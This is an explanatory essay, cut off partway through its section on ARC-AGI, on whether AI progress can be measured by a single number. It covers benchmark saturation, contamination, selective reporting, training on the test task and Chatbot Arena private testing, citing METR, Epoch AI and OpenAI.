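# Can AI progress be measured by a single number?

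## What would it mean to sum up AI progress in one number?

Researchers, companies and governments track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through test scores. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare AI models such as OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude. There are benchmarks for school arithmetic, law, competition mathematics and programming, each with its own scale. Several groups have tried to put these benchmarks on a single scale, so that one curve would show how far AI has come and how fast it is improving. Others doubt that such a curve describes anything real. The disagreement matters because AI forecasts and a November 2026 proposal to limit AI development both rely on measures of this kind.

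### How a score comes about

David Rein, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes the basic procedure in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview: a model attempts the tasks, and the testers count how many it gets right. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a guide for readers of company announcements, attributes the resulting score to four things together: the model, its settings, the harness (the software around the model, which supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries) and the scoring method.

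The same model can get very different scores on the same test depending on its settings. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, lists four scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems in the style of an American mathematics competition. The model scored 22% with no allowance for written-out reasoning, 47% with an allowance of 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), 53% with 32,000, and 58% with 64,000.

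Testers must also choose how to score answers. They can give credit if one of several attempts succeeds, or only if all of them do, which is much harder. A program that checks answers is objective but may reject a correct answer in the wrong format, while a second language model used as a judge handles nuance better but has its own biases. Testers then usually average the results into one figure, so even a single benchmark's score is a summary that loses information. José Hernández-Orallo, who studies AI evaluation, complains in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that many developers publish only this average, without showing which kinds of question the model got right. Models have answered doctoral-level science questions while miscounting the letters in "strawberry", and an average hides such unevenness.

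### Why old and new models rarely meet on the same test

A benchmark no longer separates the best models once they all score near its maximum, which researchers call saturation. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020 that covers subjects from history to genetics. Random guessing earns 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, and GPT-3, the best model when the test appeared, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Scores could rise little further, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Since 2024, all frontier models, meaning those among the most capable at the time of their release, have scored between 88% and 93%, and differences that small may be due to chance.

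Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the yearly AI Index, reports that tests meant to stay hard for years now last only months. Any benchmark has a limited range, with a floor where weak models all score near zero (or near the guessing rate) and a ceiling where strong models bunch together. The results Epoch AI has collected on three mathematics tests show how little these ranges overlap. A dash means its data contain no result.

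| Model | GSM8K (school word problems) | OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | FrontierMath (very hard problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, February 2023 | 11% | – | – |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | – | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning), August 2025 | – | 91% | 27% |

GSM8K separates LLaMA-7B from GPT-4 well but would reveal little about any stronger model. FrontierMath is useful for GPT-5 but useless for every model above it in the table. Comparing two models on the same test can also mislead. GPT-4 scored 1% and GPT-5 scored 91%, but a far weaker model than GPT-4 would also have scored about zero, so the 90-point gap shows only that GPT-5 is a good deal better.

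There are also practical obstacles. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. METR (2026) explains that some models were no longer publicly available and that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a substantially different harness. GPT-2 could only continue a text. Rein says one reasonable way to test it is to look at the probability it assigns to each possible answer, and that method does not carry over to a long programming job. Even with the same questions, a model from 2020 and one from 2026 would in effect take different tests.

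Old and new tests also can't simply be joined into one continuous scale. MMLU's successor, Humanity's Last Exam, is plainly harder, but Lee points out that there is no obvious way to say how much harder. Steve Newman makes a related point in his 2025 essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, using a chart of scores on many tests over the years. Someone who looked at the speech recognition line in 2013 might have guessed its value for 2015, but they could not have predicted from it that reading comprehension scores would rise sharply after 2016.

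### Three candidates and their stated limits

Three measures are now candidates for a single number that sums up AI progress. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models on a single scale estimated from their scores on dozens of benchmarks. METR reports a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure on the grounds that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores is unclear. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* for pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token of text held back from its training.

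None of the three is presented as a complete measure. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. In a list of limitations published by METR (2026), one of the time horizon paper's main authors notes that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. Horizons on computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and research tasks. In his own list of caveats, reproduced in Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki concedes that pretraining loss does not correspond directly to any task people care about.

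Some critics object to the unit of measurement. A rise from 40% to 60% on a test does not mean 50% more ability, and a combined index has a similar problem because its scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and it could have picked other values. Other critics object to what the measures cover. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the progress curves with records of work inside two AI companies. Models reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment by Naam, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Task lengths extrapolated from the ECI were 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI. The adjustment is debatable, and work inside a company differs from test tasks in more ways than length, but a gap that large is hard to explain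 by how the figures were calculated.

METR's latest results support the same conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the second half of its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued for some capabilities, but that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful when the task was to design new AI evaluations, which called for judgment.

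Developers have an incentive to score well, and Epoch AI acknowledges that they can optimise for particular benchmarks. It sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do so more aggressively. An index built from those scores will overrate such models.

### Weak and strong forms of the two views

People who argue about single measures often talk past one another, because each side has a modest version and an ambitious one.

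The weak form of the single-measure view is that you can predict most of a model's benchmark scores well from a single number assigned to that model. The strong form adds that one underlying quantity grows as AI advances and makes the scores rise. Epoch AI leans somewhat towards the strong form when it likens the ECI to an IQ test and speaks of a broad, underlying capability. Pachocki goes further and treats new abilities, from fluent conversation to advanced mathematics, as emerging from progress on a single metric.

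The task-by-task view holds, in its weak form, that no single benchmark should stand for progress as a whole and, in its strong form, that there is no general progress, only successive wins on chosen tests. Dean Valentine, a startup founder, came close to the strong form in a post quoted at length in *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit* (Romero, 2025). He had tried the models released between August 2024 and the spring of 2025 on his company's own work, and judged that their reported gains were "not reflective of economic usefulness or generality". Later evidence counts against this as a general claim. In remarks quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki reports that a later OpenAI model began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics, where no model could have been trained on the answers.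 These results are evidence against the idea that only test scores rise, but solutions in mathematics are easy to check, so it is unclear how far the gains spread to other fields.

The two weak forms can both be true, and Epoch AI's figures give an example. Among the models it lists for GSM8K, those with an ECI between 92 and 96 solve 7% to 25% of the problems, and those above 122 solve 90% or more. The index clearly predicts a good deal about these scores, though some of the agreement is built in because Epoch AI used the same scores to estimate it. Yet Falcon-180B, a large general model, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small one made for programming, both have an ECI of about 114 but score 54% and 84% on GSM8K. A single benchmark is still a poor substitute for the index, since GSM8K alone would put these two models far apart.

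Only the strong forms contradict each other, and a good fit between index and scores does not show which is right. If companies spent more every year on every popular test, all the scores would rise together and one number would predict them well, even without any general ability behind them. Mowshowitz raises a similar doubt about pretraining loss, asking how much of its correlation with mathematical ability comes from everything improving over time. Newman suggests a position between the extremes, in which AI may improve at most kinds of work but at different rates, much as solar panels have become cheaper faster than wind turbines. One could average those rates, but the result might not describe any particular kind of work.

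### Four jobs for a number

How much it matters who is right depends on what the number is for. Ranking models is the least demanding use, because any measure that puts the better model higher will do, whatever its unit. But even a ranking can't reliably separate models with close scores. Epoch AI estimated Gemini 3 Pro at 154 and GPT-5.2 at 152 on the ECI, with overlapping uncertainty ranges of roughly 152 to 158 and 149 to 157. METR likewise says in its list of limitations that it makes little sense to ask whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

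Measuring the rate of progress also requires equal steps on the scale to stand for equal amounts of progress. If three models released a year apart score 130, 140 and 150, progress looks steady. Stretching the top of the scale so that the last model scores 160 would leave the ranking unchanged but double the measured progress in the second year. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval accounts for noise in the data, but not for the possibility that a point on the index represents a different amount of progress in 2026 than it did in 2024. METR also cautioned that the index covers easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement.

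A forecast needs a meaningful rate and a reason to expect the pattern to continue beyond the data. METR's original trend, in which the time horizon doubled every six to seven months, put models at month-long tasks in 2030. Writing in April 2026, Lee assumed the same pace but arrived at 2028 because the starting point had moved. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, well above the old trend line, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans nearly four doublings, or about two years of progress at the same pace. Assumptions about the shape of the curve can matter even more. METR points to a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project in which one parameter, for how much easier or harder each further doubling becomes, can shift the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

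Limiting development is the most demanding use of a single number. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on thresholds, based on pretraining loss "and other measurements", and stay below them until monitoring and safety methods have reached a stated milestone. This requires rival companies to compute the number in the same way. Microsoft could report a comparable figure for its MAI-2 Base model because it uses the same method as OpenAI to split text into tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called that access a special case. The number must also track whatever makes a model dangerous. Pachocki says that letting a model reason step by step before it answers drastically increases its capabilities without changing its pretraining loss. A company could therefore respect a limit on loss alone and still build a much more capable system. Pachocki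 did not name a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

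## Why do benchmarks become popular and then fall out of use?

Well-known AI benchmarks tend to go through the same stages. Researchers publish a test that current models fail. Developers quote it when they launch a model, since a big jump on a hard test makes good publicity. Scores climb quickly at first. They then slow down because the easy gains run out and faulty questions keep the highest attainable score below 100%. Developers then have little to announce, so they mention the test less often, and someone publishes a harder one. Lee describes this as a natural life cycle. The cycle took about five years for MMLU, the multiple-choice test from 2020, and eighteen months for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test.

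### How MMLU rose and levelled off

MMLU was itself a replacement for earlier benchmarks. In 2018 researchers published GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and the best models passed the human score within a year. Models passed the human score on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, about as quickly. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues concluded that such tests missed important parts of language understanding, and built MMLU around subjects that people have to study. Students collected 15,908 questions in 57 subjects from free sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam.

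MMLU was hard for models in 2020. Three smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and only the largest clearly did. Even that model was uneven, scoring 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry. GPT-2 got its score after extra training on question answering, while GPT-3 was given only a few examples in its prompt, so the first two points on the MMLU curve come from different procedures. UnifiedQA, a specialised model about one sixteenth the size of GPT-3, beat both with 48.9% after training on other question-answering datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at roughly 89.8%, partly by educated guess, and thought MMLU was likely to be an "enduring and informative goalpost".

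| Model | Date | MMLU score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | tested in 2020 | 32.4% | – |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 43.9% | +11.5 points |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86.4% | +42.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 88.7% | +2.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 90.2% | +1.5 points |

About three quarters of the rise came between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) featured MMLU prominently, comparing GPT-4's accuracy in many languages with the English scores of earlier models. An MMLU score was still in a headline two years later, in Buntz (2025), *OpenAI claims GPT-4.1 sets new 90%+ standard in MMLU reasoning benchmark*. GPT-4.1 scored only 1.5 points higher than its predecessor and had about three points left to gain.

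### Why the maximum is below 100%

The ceiling near 93% comes from *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024). Fourteen experts checked 100 randomly chosen questions in each of the 57 subjects. Some questions had the wrong answer in the key, and others had two correct answers or none. Some made no sense because part of the original was missing, such as an econometrics question about a missing "equation 16". In virology, 57% of the checked questions had a fault. Across all subjects, more than 9% of the checked questions did. After adjusting for the different sizes of the subjects, the estimate for the full test was 6.49%.

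Faulty questions also distort comparisons between models. Llama 3.1 405B came eighth among ten leading models on all 100 virology questions, but joint first on the 43 sound ones. With so few questions, each answer was worth more than two points, and a single answer separated joint first place from fifth. The change in ranking is therefore weak evidence that Llama was better than it had seemed, and stronger evidence that a subject score on MMLU can't rank leading models.

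93% is not a strict limit either. A model can match a wrong answer key by luck, or because the question and its key were in its training data, so a score of 97% on MMLU would be a reason for suspicion. In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, which Gema and colleagues regard as possible evidence of memorisation.

### How a test leaves the headlines

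A list of recent commercial releases in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) includes MMLU for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out between December 2025 and February 2026. For GPT-5.4, released in March, it includes MMLU-Pro, a harder version. Lee's statement in April 2026 that AI companies had stopped reporting MMLU scores in the past year is therefore too simple.

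The decline is clearer in launch announcements. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded which benchmarks eleven developers quoted in announcements during 2025. MMLU ranked 35th in popularity among closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service, but first among fully open-source models. This is probably because open-source models are usually smaller and weaker, so their MMLU scores still differ enough to be worth quoting, while the best models' scores no longer do.

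MMLU has had several successors. MMLU-Pro added six plausible wrong options to each question and included more college-level problems. Dan Hendrycks, who co-authored MMLU, also co-authored Humanity's Last Exam, which followed in early 2025. The paper called it the "final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The best model at its release scored 13.4%, and by April 2026 Gemini 3.1 had reached 44.7%. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions. This did little to slow its adoption, as more than 60% of the mentions that Baack and colleagues found in announcements came after the FutureHouse review.

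### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, tests programming on real problem reports from twelve open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the project's code from before the repair, then changes the code to fix the problem. Hidden tests check whether the change works and breaks nothing else. Many of the tasks were unclear or unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three engineers per task, and kept 500. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presented this smaller set as a more reliable measure of whether models can solve real software issues.

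Developers quickly adopted SWE-bench Verified. In spring 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* listed the model's score of 54.6% first among "industry standard measures". Progress then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the six months to February 2026. On 23 February, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

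A coding benchmark can fall out of use because its hidden tests reject correct work. OpenAI selected 138 tasks from one such benchmark that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required a detail that the task description didn't mention. One task accepted only solutions containing a function called "get_annotation", a name the description didn't give. In other cases, the tests covered more than the description did. For example, one task described a single bug in a mathematics library but came with tests for three.

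These figures imply a rough ceiling, like MMLU's. About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score was already 80.9%. The estimate assumes that the faulty tasks are impossible and that every task outside the audit is sound, but neither assumption is quite true. GPT-5.2, for example, had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

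That success suggested the other reason, which is that models had seen the answers. The twelve projects are public, and many developers train models on them. In one of the 31 tasks, the tests required a setting that the description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a chat version of GPT-5.2 about every task, over as many as 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the description for some tasks, and Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number.

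The evidence that models had seen some of the tasks is strong. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but gives no figure for how much this raised the scores. Its conclusion that further gains no longer reflect better programming therefore goes somewhat beyond what its audit showed. OpenAI competes on this test, but self-interest is not an obvious explanation, because it was withdrawing a benchmark it had made and first found the problem in its own models.

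OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and its checks found fewer and milder signs of exposure there. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still lists that test, labeled "Flawed," and reports results on 484 of its 500 tasks. Epoch AI made large changes to its harness for the test in February 2026, so its results from before and after the changes may not be comparable.

### How many benchmarks are saturated?

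MMLU and SWE-bench Verified are famous cases and may not be typical. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They started with 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 official reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports, used only text, had a clear scoring procedure and had up-to-date results for several models. They then added some widely cited tests and others that filled gaps, such as tests in languages other than English.

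Under one definition, a benchmark is saturated when its best models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest result anyone has observed. The saturation index measures this using the gap in score between the best and fifth-best models. Dividing the gap by its standard error, which is the amount of variation to expect from chance, gives R, and the index is exp(−R²). It is near 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error and near 0 when the gap is large.

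On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth best 98.2%. The gap was 1 point and the standard error 3.4 points, so their ratio, R, was about 0.3 and the index was 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap was 11.4 points and the standard error 9.3, which gives an index of 0.22. Of the sixty benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation, and 14 of those were above 0.9.

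"Nearly half" is uncertain, though, because it depends on how the researchers calculated the standard error. Some benchmarks in the sample have a few dozen questions and others have hundreds of thousands. To keep the largest from dominating, the researchers treated each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions. MATH-500, for example, counts as having about 22. With all 500, its standard error would fall to 0.7 points and its index to 0.14, which is in their "low" category. When they tested the effect of this choice, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five categories. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

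The index also measures only how close the best models' scores are to each other, regardless of how high they are. LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly replace its questions, gets 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and point out that a new kind of model can spread the scores out again. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore still have plenty of room for higher scores.

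The researchers also asked which features of a benchmark go with a high index, using a regression that considers the features together.

| Feature | Link with saturation | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Older tests are more saturated | Taken alone, the trend (43% of tests under two years old, 55% of those over five) is not statistically significant |
| Number of questions | Larger tests are less saturated | The index is calculated partly from the number of questions |
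| Secret test questions | None found | Only 4 of the 60 tests keep them secret |
| Multiple choice or free answers | None found | The two groups are of similar size and age |
| Several languages or English only | None once age is considered | Multilingual tests are 16 months younger on average |
| Citations and use in developers' reports | None once age is considered | Many of the tests had to appear in five reports to be included |
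| Questions written by experts | Less saturated at similar ages | The groups differ in age, so the effect is uncertain |

After allowing for age, the correlation between how often developers report a test and how saturated it is was only 0.05. This is surprising, because if competition between developers saturated tests, the most reported tests should be the most saturated. But the sample left out many rarely used tests, which makes a link harder to detect. Age could also explain saturation in more than one way. Akhtar and colleagues favour repeated optimisation against a fixed target, but acknowledge that their data can't identify the cause. Models have also had more time to improve since an older test was released, and the test was designed for weaker models.

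Label errors are common too. Two thirds of the benchmarks had documented quality problems, including wrong answers, ambiguous questions, and test material that had leaked into training data. These benchmarks were more saturated than the others, but they were also nearly two years older on average, so people have had longer to look for their faults.

### Which tests developers choose to report

Turnover matters more because developers don't all move from one test to the next together. Baack and colleagues' dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, covers 139 model releases from 2025 by eleven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The announcements for 112 of these releases quoted at least one benchmark, and together they quoted 231 different ones. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release.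 The most popular, a 2025 mathematics competition called AIME, appeared in 46.8% of announcements, the tenth most popular in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

Some of this variety is harmless, because the dataset includes models that produce images, audio or video, which need different tests from a programming model. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards, the more technical documents that accompany many releases and often contain further results. But the fragmentation extends beyond publicity material. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) initially found 416 candidate benchmarks in the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026.

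Developers may present the same test as evidence of different things. LiveCodeBench was designed to measure programming, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek and Mistral have listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers also increasingly write their own tests. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models. Ten were OpenAI's, and more than half of the 36 dated from 2025.

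### How every developer can be in the lead

With so many tests to choose from, almost any developer can find one on which its model comes first. Suppose eleven equally good models took all 231 tests and chance decided each winner. Each model would win 21 on average, and its developer could publicize those results. Even a weak model with a one in fifty chance of winning any given test would have a 99% chance of winning at least one. The 99% figure assumes that the results of different tests are independent. The more closely scores rise and fall together, the fewer tests a weak model will win, so developers' room for selective reporting depends partly on how general AI ability is.

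Developers can also choose which models to compare theirs with. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, it reported a gain of more than 21 points over GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had not included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reportedly reached 70% on the same test, about 15 points more than GPT-4.1. Even if OpenAI's figures were accurate, readers would not learn from them that a competitor had reportedly scored much higher.

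It is harder to prove that developers leave out results because the scores are bad. Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks now serve as marketing tools as much as scientific ones, and their data fit that conclusion. But the dataset includes only the tests developers quoted, not any others they ran or how their models scored on those. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) has the same problem with two models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, which have no published score on GPQA Diamond, a popular set of doctoral-level science questions. Their developers may never have run the test, or may have run it and withheld the result.

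Gaps in published scores are a problem for anyone who wants a single measure, whatever the motive for them. Two models may have few tests in common, and a model's published scores are more likely to come from tests it does well on. Even scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable, because developers sometimes run it with different harnesses.

### Does turnover count against general progress?

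The history of these tests shows that no single one can serve as a long-term measure of AI progress. The MMLU score rose by less than four points from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, while in the same years models went from failing almost every problem on OTIS Mock AIME to solving most of them. Someone who followed only MMLU would think that progress almost stopped in 2023.

The rise and fall of benchmarks doesn't show whether AI has one general ability or has only succeeded on a series of unrelated tests. If models had a single general ability that grew steadily, scores on each fixed test would still rise from near the minimum to near the maximum, and harder tests would reach that point later. Developers would still abandon each test once it stopped distinguishing between their models. The same sequence would appear if there were no general ability and companies simply prepared for one test after another.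 Saturation can even be good news, because scores near the maximum on a sound test of a well-defined task may mean that models have mastered the task.

Whether a new benchmark measures the same skills as the one it replaces matters more than the replacement itself. MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench Pro are harder versions of earlier tests and measure much the same skills. Other changes bring in new subjects. During 2025, tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge appeared less often in announcements, while tests of agents (models that carry out multi-step work with tools) appeared more often. All twelve strategic planning benchmarks in Benchmarking-Cultures-25 were new that year. A curve running from MMLU to tests of this kind could mix real improvement with a change in what developers want to advertise.

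A better way to decide between the two views is to test models on a new benchmark before developers have had time to prepare for it. If the models that led on the old tests also lead on the new one by similar margins, they probably share some ability that both tests measure. If the order changes completely, the earlier wins were probably specific to the old tests.

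## Does competition over benchmarks raise general ability or only scores?

Suppose a company's latest model scores 70% on a benchmark where its previous model scored 40%, and someone then gives both models an equally hard new test that no developer has prepared for. If the gain came from benchmark chasing, which means working to raise the score whether or not the underlying ability improves as much, the latest model should do little better than 40% on the new test. If the model has become generally more capable, it should score about 70%. A score of 55% would mean that about half of the gain carried over.

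In practice, this comparison is always imperfect. New tests are usually harder than old ones, so all models may score near zero at first and show no gain even if their ability has improved. A test also stops being new soon after publication, because developers can then train for it. Finally, new questions can reveal that a model had only memorised the old ones, but they don't show whether it has improved at other kinds of task. A model trained heavily on algebra would do well on new algebra problems even if it had improved at nothing else.

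### How a score can rise without the ability

The best-known problem is that test questions end up in the training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Developers can search for such leaks by comparing texts. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a search that checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Searching only for identical wording misses paraphrased questions and datasets derived from a benchmark, according to the review of earlier research in *BAITBENCH* (2026). A secret test can also leak if a developer repeatedly submits models to it and keeps the changes that raise the score.

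Developers can also train a model on other tasks of the same form, such as multiple-choice questions before a multiple-choice exam. This isn't cheating, but the model may learn more about the format than about the subject. A company that submits many versions of a model and publishes only the best result benefits from luck as well as quality. Finally, people can write useful strategies for the test into the harness, so that the score partly measures their work.

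### Training on the test task

Around 2024, newer open models seemed to perform much better than older ones trained with the same computing power. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examined how much of this advantage came from preparation for the tests. They took 56 base models (models not yet trained as chatbots), ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and split them into those from before and after November 2023. They chose that date because developers began reporting around then that they mixed question-and-answer material into pretraining or chose training data by its effect on benchmark scores.

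The researchers then ran all the models on MMLU and on GSM8K, the test of school word problems, and fitted this equation to the results:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used to pretrain it, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. This advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

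Next, they gave every model the same extra training before the test. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' advantage fell to 0.5 points on both tests, which is not statistically significant. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had similar training.

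The researchers could also produce the advantage on purpose. When they gave the extra training to only one group of older models, that group led the group without it by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. The newer models' advantage also depended on the form of the questions. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, testers normally check which answer a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no real advantage in that form (0.1 points), but they led by 12.0 points when the researchers listed the same answers as options to choose from. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the difference, because the questions were the same both times, and the newer models had instead become better at multiple choice. Their lead on MMLU similarly shrank from 6.8 points to 0.8 once the options were no longer listed.

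This is strong evidence that training on the test task can look like progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate that the newer models' improvement in the best score for a given amount of computation is one-sixth as large after the adjustment. They found the same problem on five more benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, and in 36 chat models.

The study is weaker evidence against general progress, though. It compares models at equal computation, while the computation used to train frontier models kept growing, and models trained with more computation still did better after the adjustment. The equation also fitted MMLU scores more closely than before (R², the share of the variation it explains, rose from 0.943 to 0.989), because differences in preparation had partly hidden a regular improvement with scale.

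The proposed remedy is to give every model the same extra training before the test. The researchers compare this to the 1968 Olympics in high-altitude Mexico City, after which the organisers left altitude training open to all athletes rather than banning it. The remedy is practical for open models, but outsiders cannot give most closed frontier models the extra training, so they have to look for tests on which preparation helps less.

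### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena seemed to avoid the problem of leaked questions because it has no fixed list of them. Visitors type any request they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings that account for the strength of each model's opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the site let a few companies, notably Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, test many unreleased versions privately without having to publish every result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

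Choosing the highest-rated of 27 versions raises a model's rating even if all the versions are equally good, because every rating contains some random error. If the typical error were 10 points, the highest-rated of 27 equal versions would be rated about 20 points too high on average. Where the versions really differ, part of the gain is real, because the company also ends up with a better model, at least in the judgment of Arena's voters.

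Frequent testing also gives companies more training data, because they receive the requests that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The researchers also trained models with different amounts of this data. Raising its share of the training mix from zero to 70% lifted the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena-style requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The comparison doesn't measure how much the model improved at other work.

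LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They thanked the researchers and promised improvements, but disputed several claims, including that testing before release could raise a rating by more than 100 points. They also put the share of open models at 40.9%, not 8.8%. That disagreement is mostly about definitions, because the 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models brings the total in *The Leaderboard Illusion* to nearly 39%.

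The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and that they began the study because they thought the site was showing one of those models too rarely. Their main proposals are that Arena should publish every private result and cap the number of private versions at, for example, three. These changes would remove most of the room for selection, regardless of who is right about the size of its effect.

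### ARC-AGI and the attempt to make preparation useless

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, that he meant to be hard to prepare for. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Solving the puzzles requires no schooling, each puzzle has its own rule, and the official scores come from puzzles that developers never see.

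ARC-AGI-1 lasted much longer than most benchmarks. The winners of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried combinations of handwritten operations, and the best entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. Language models did badly until OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason step by step before they answer.

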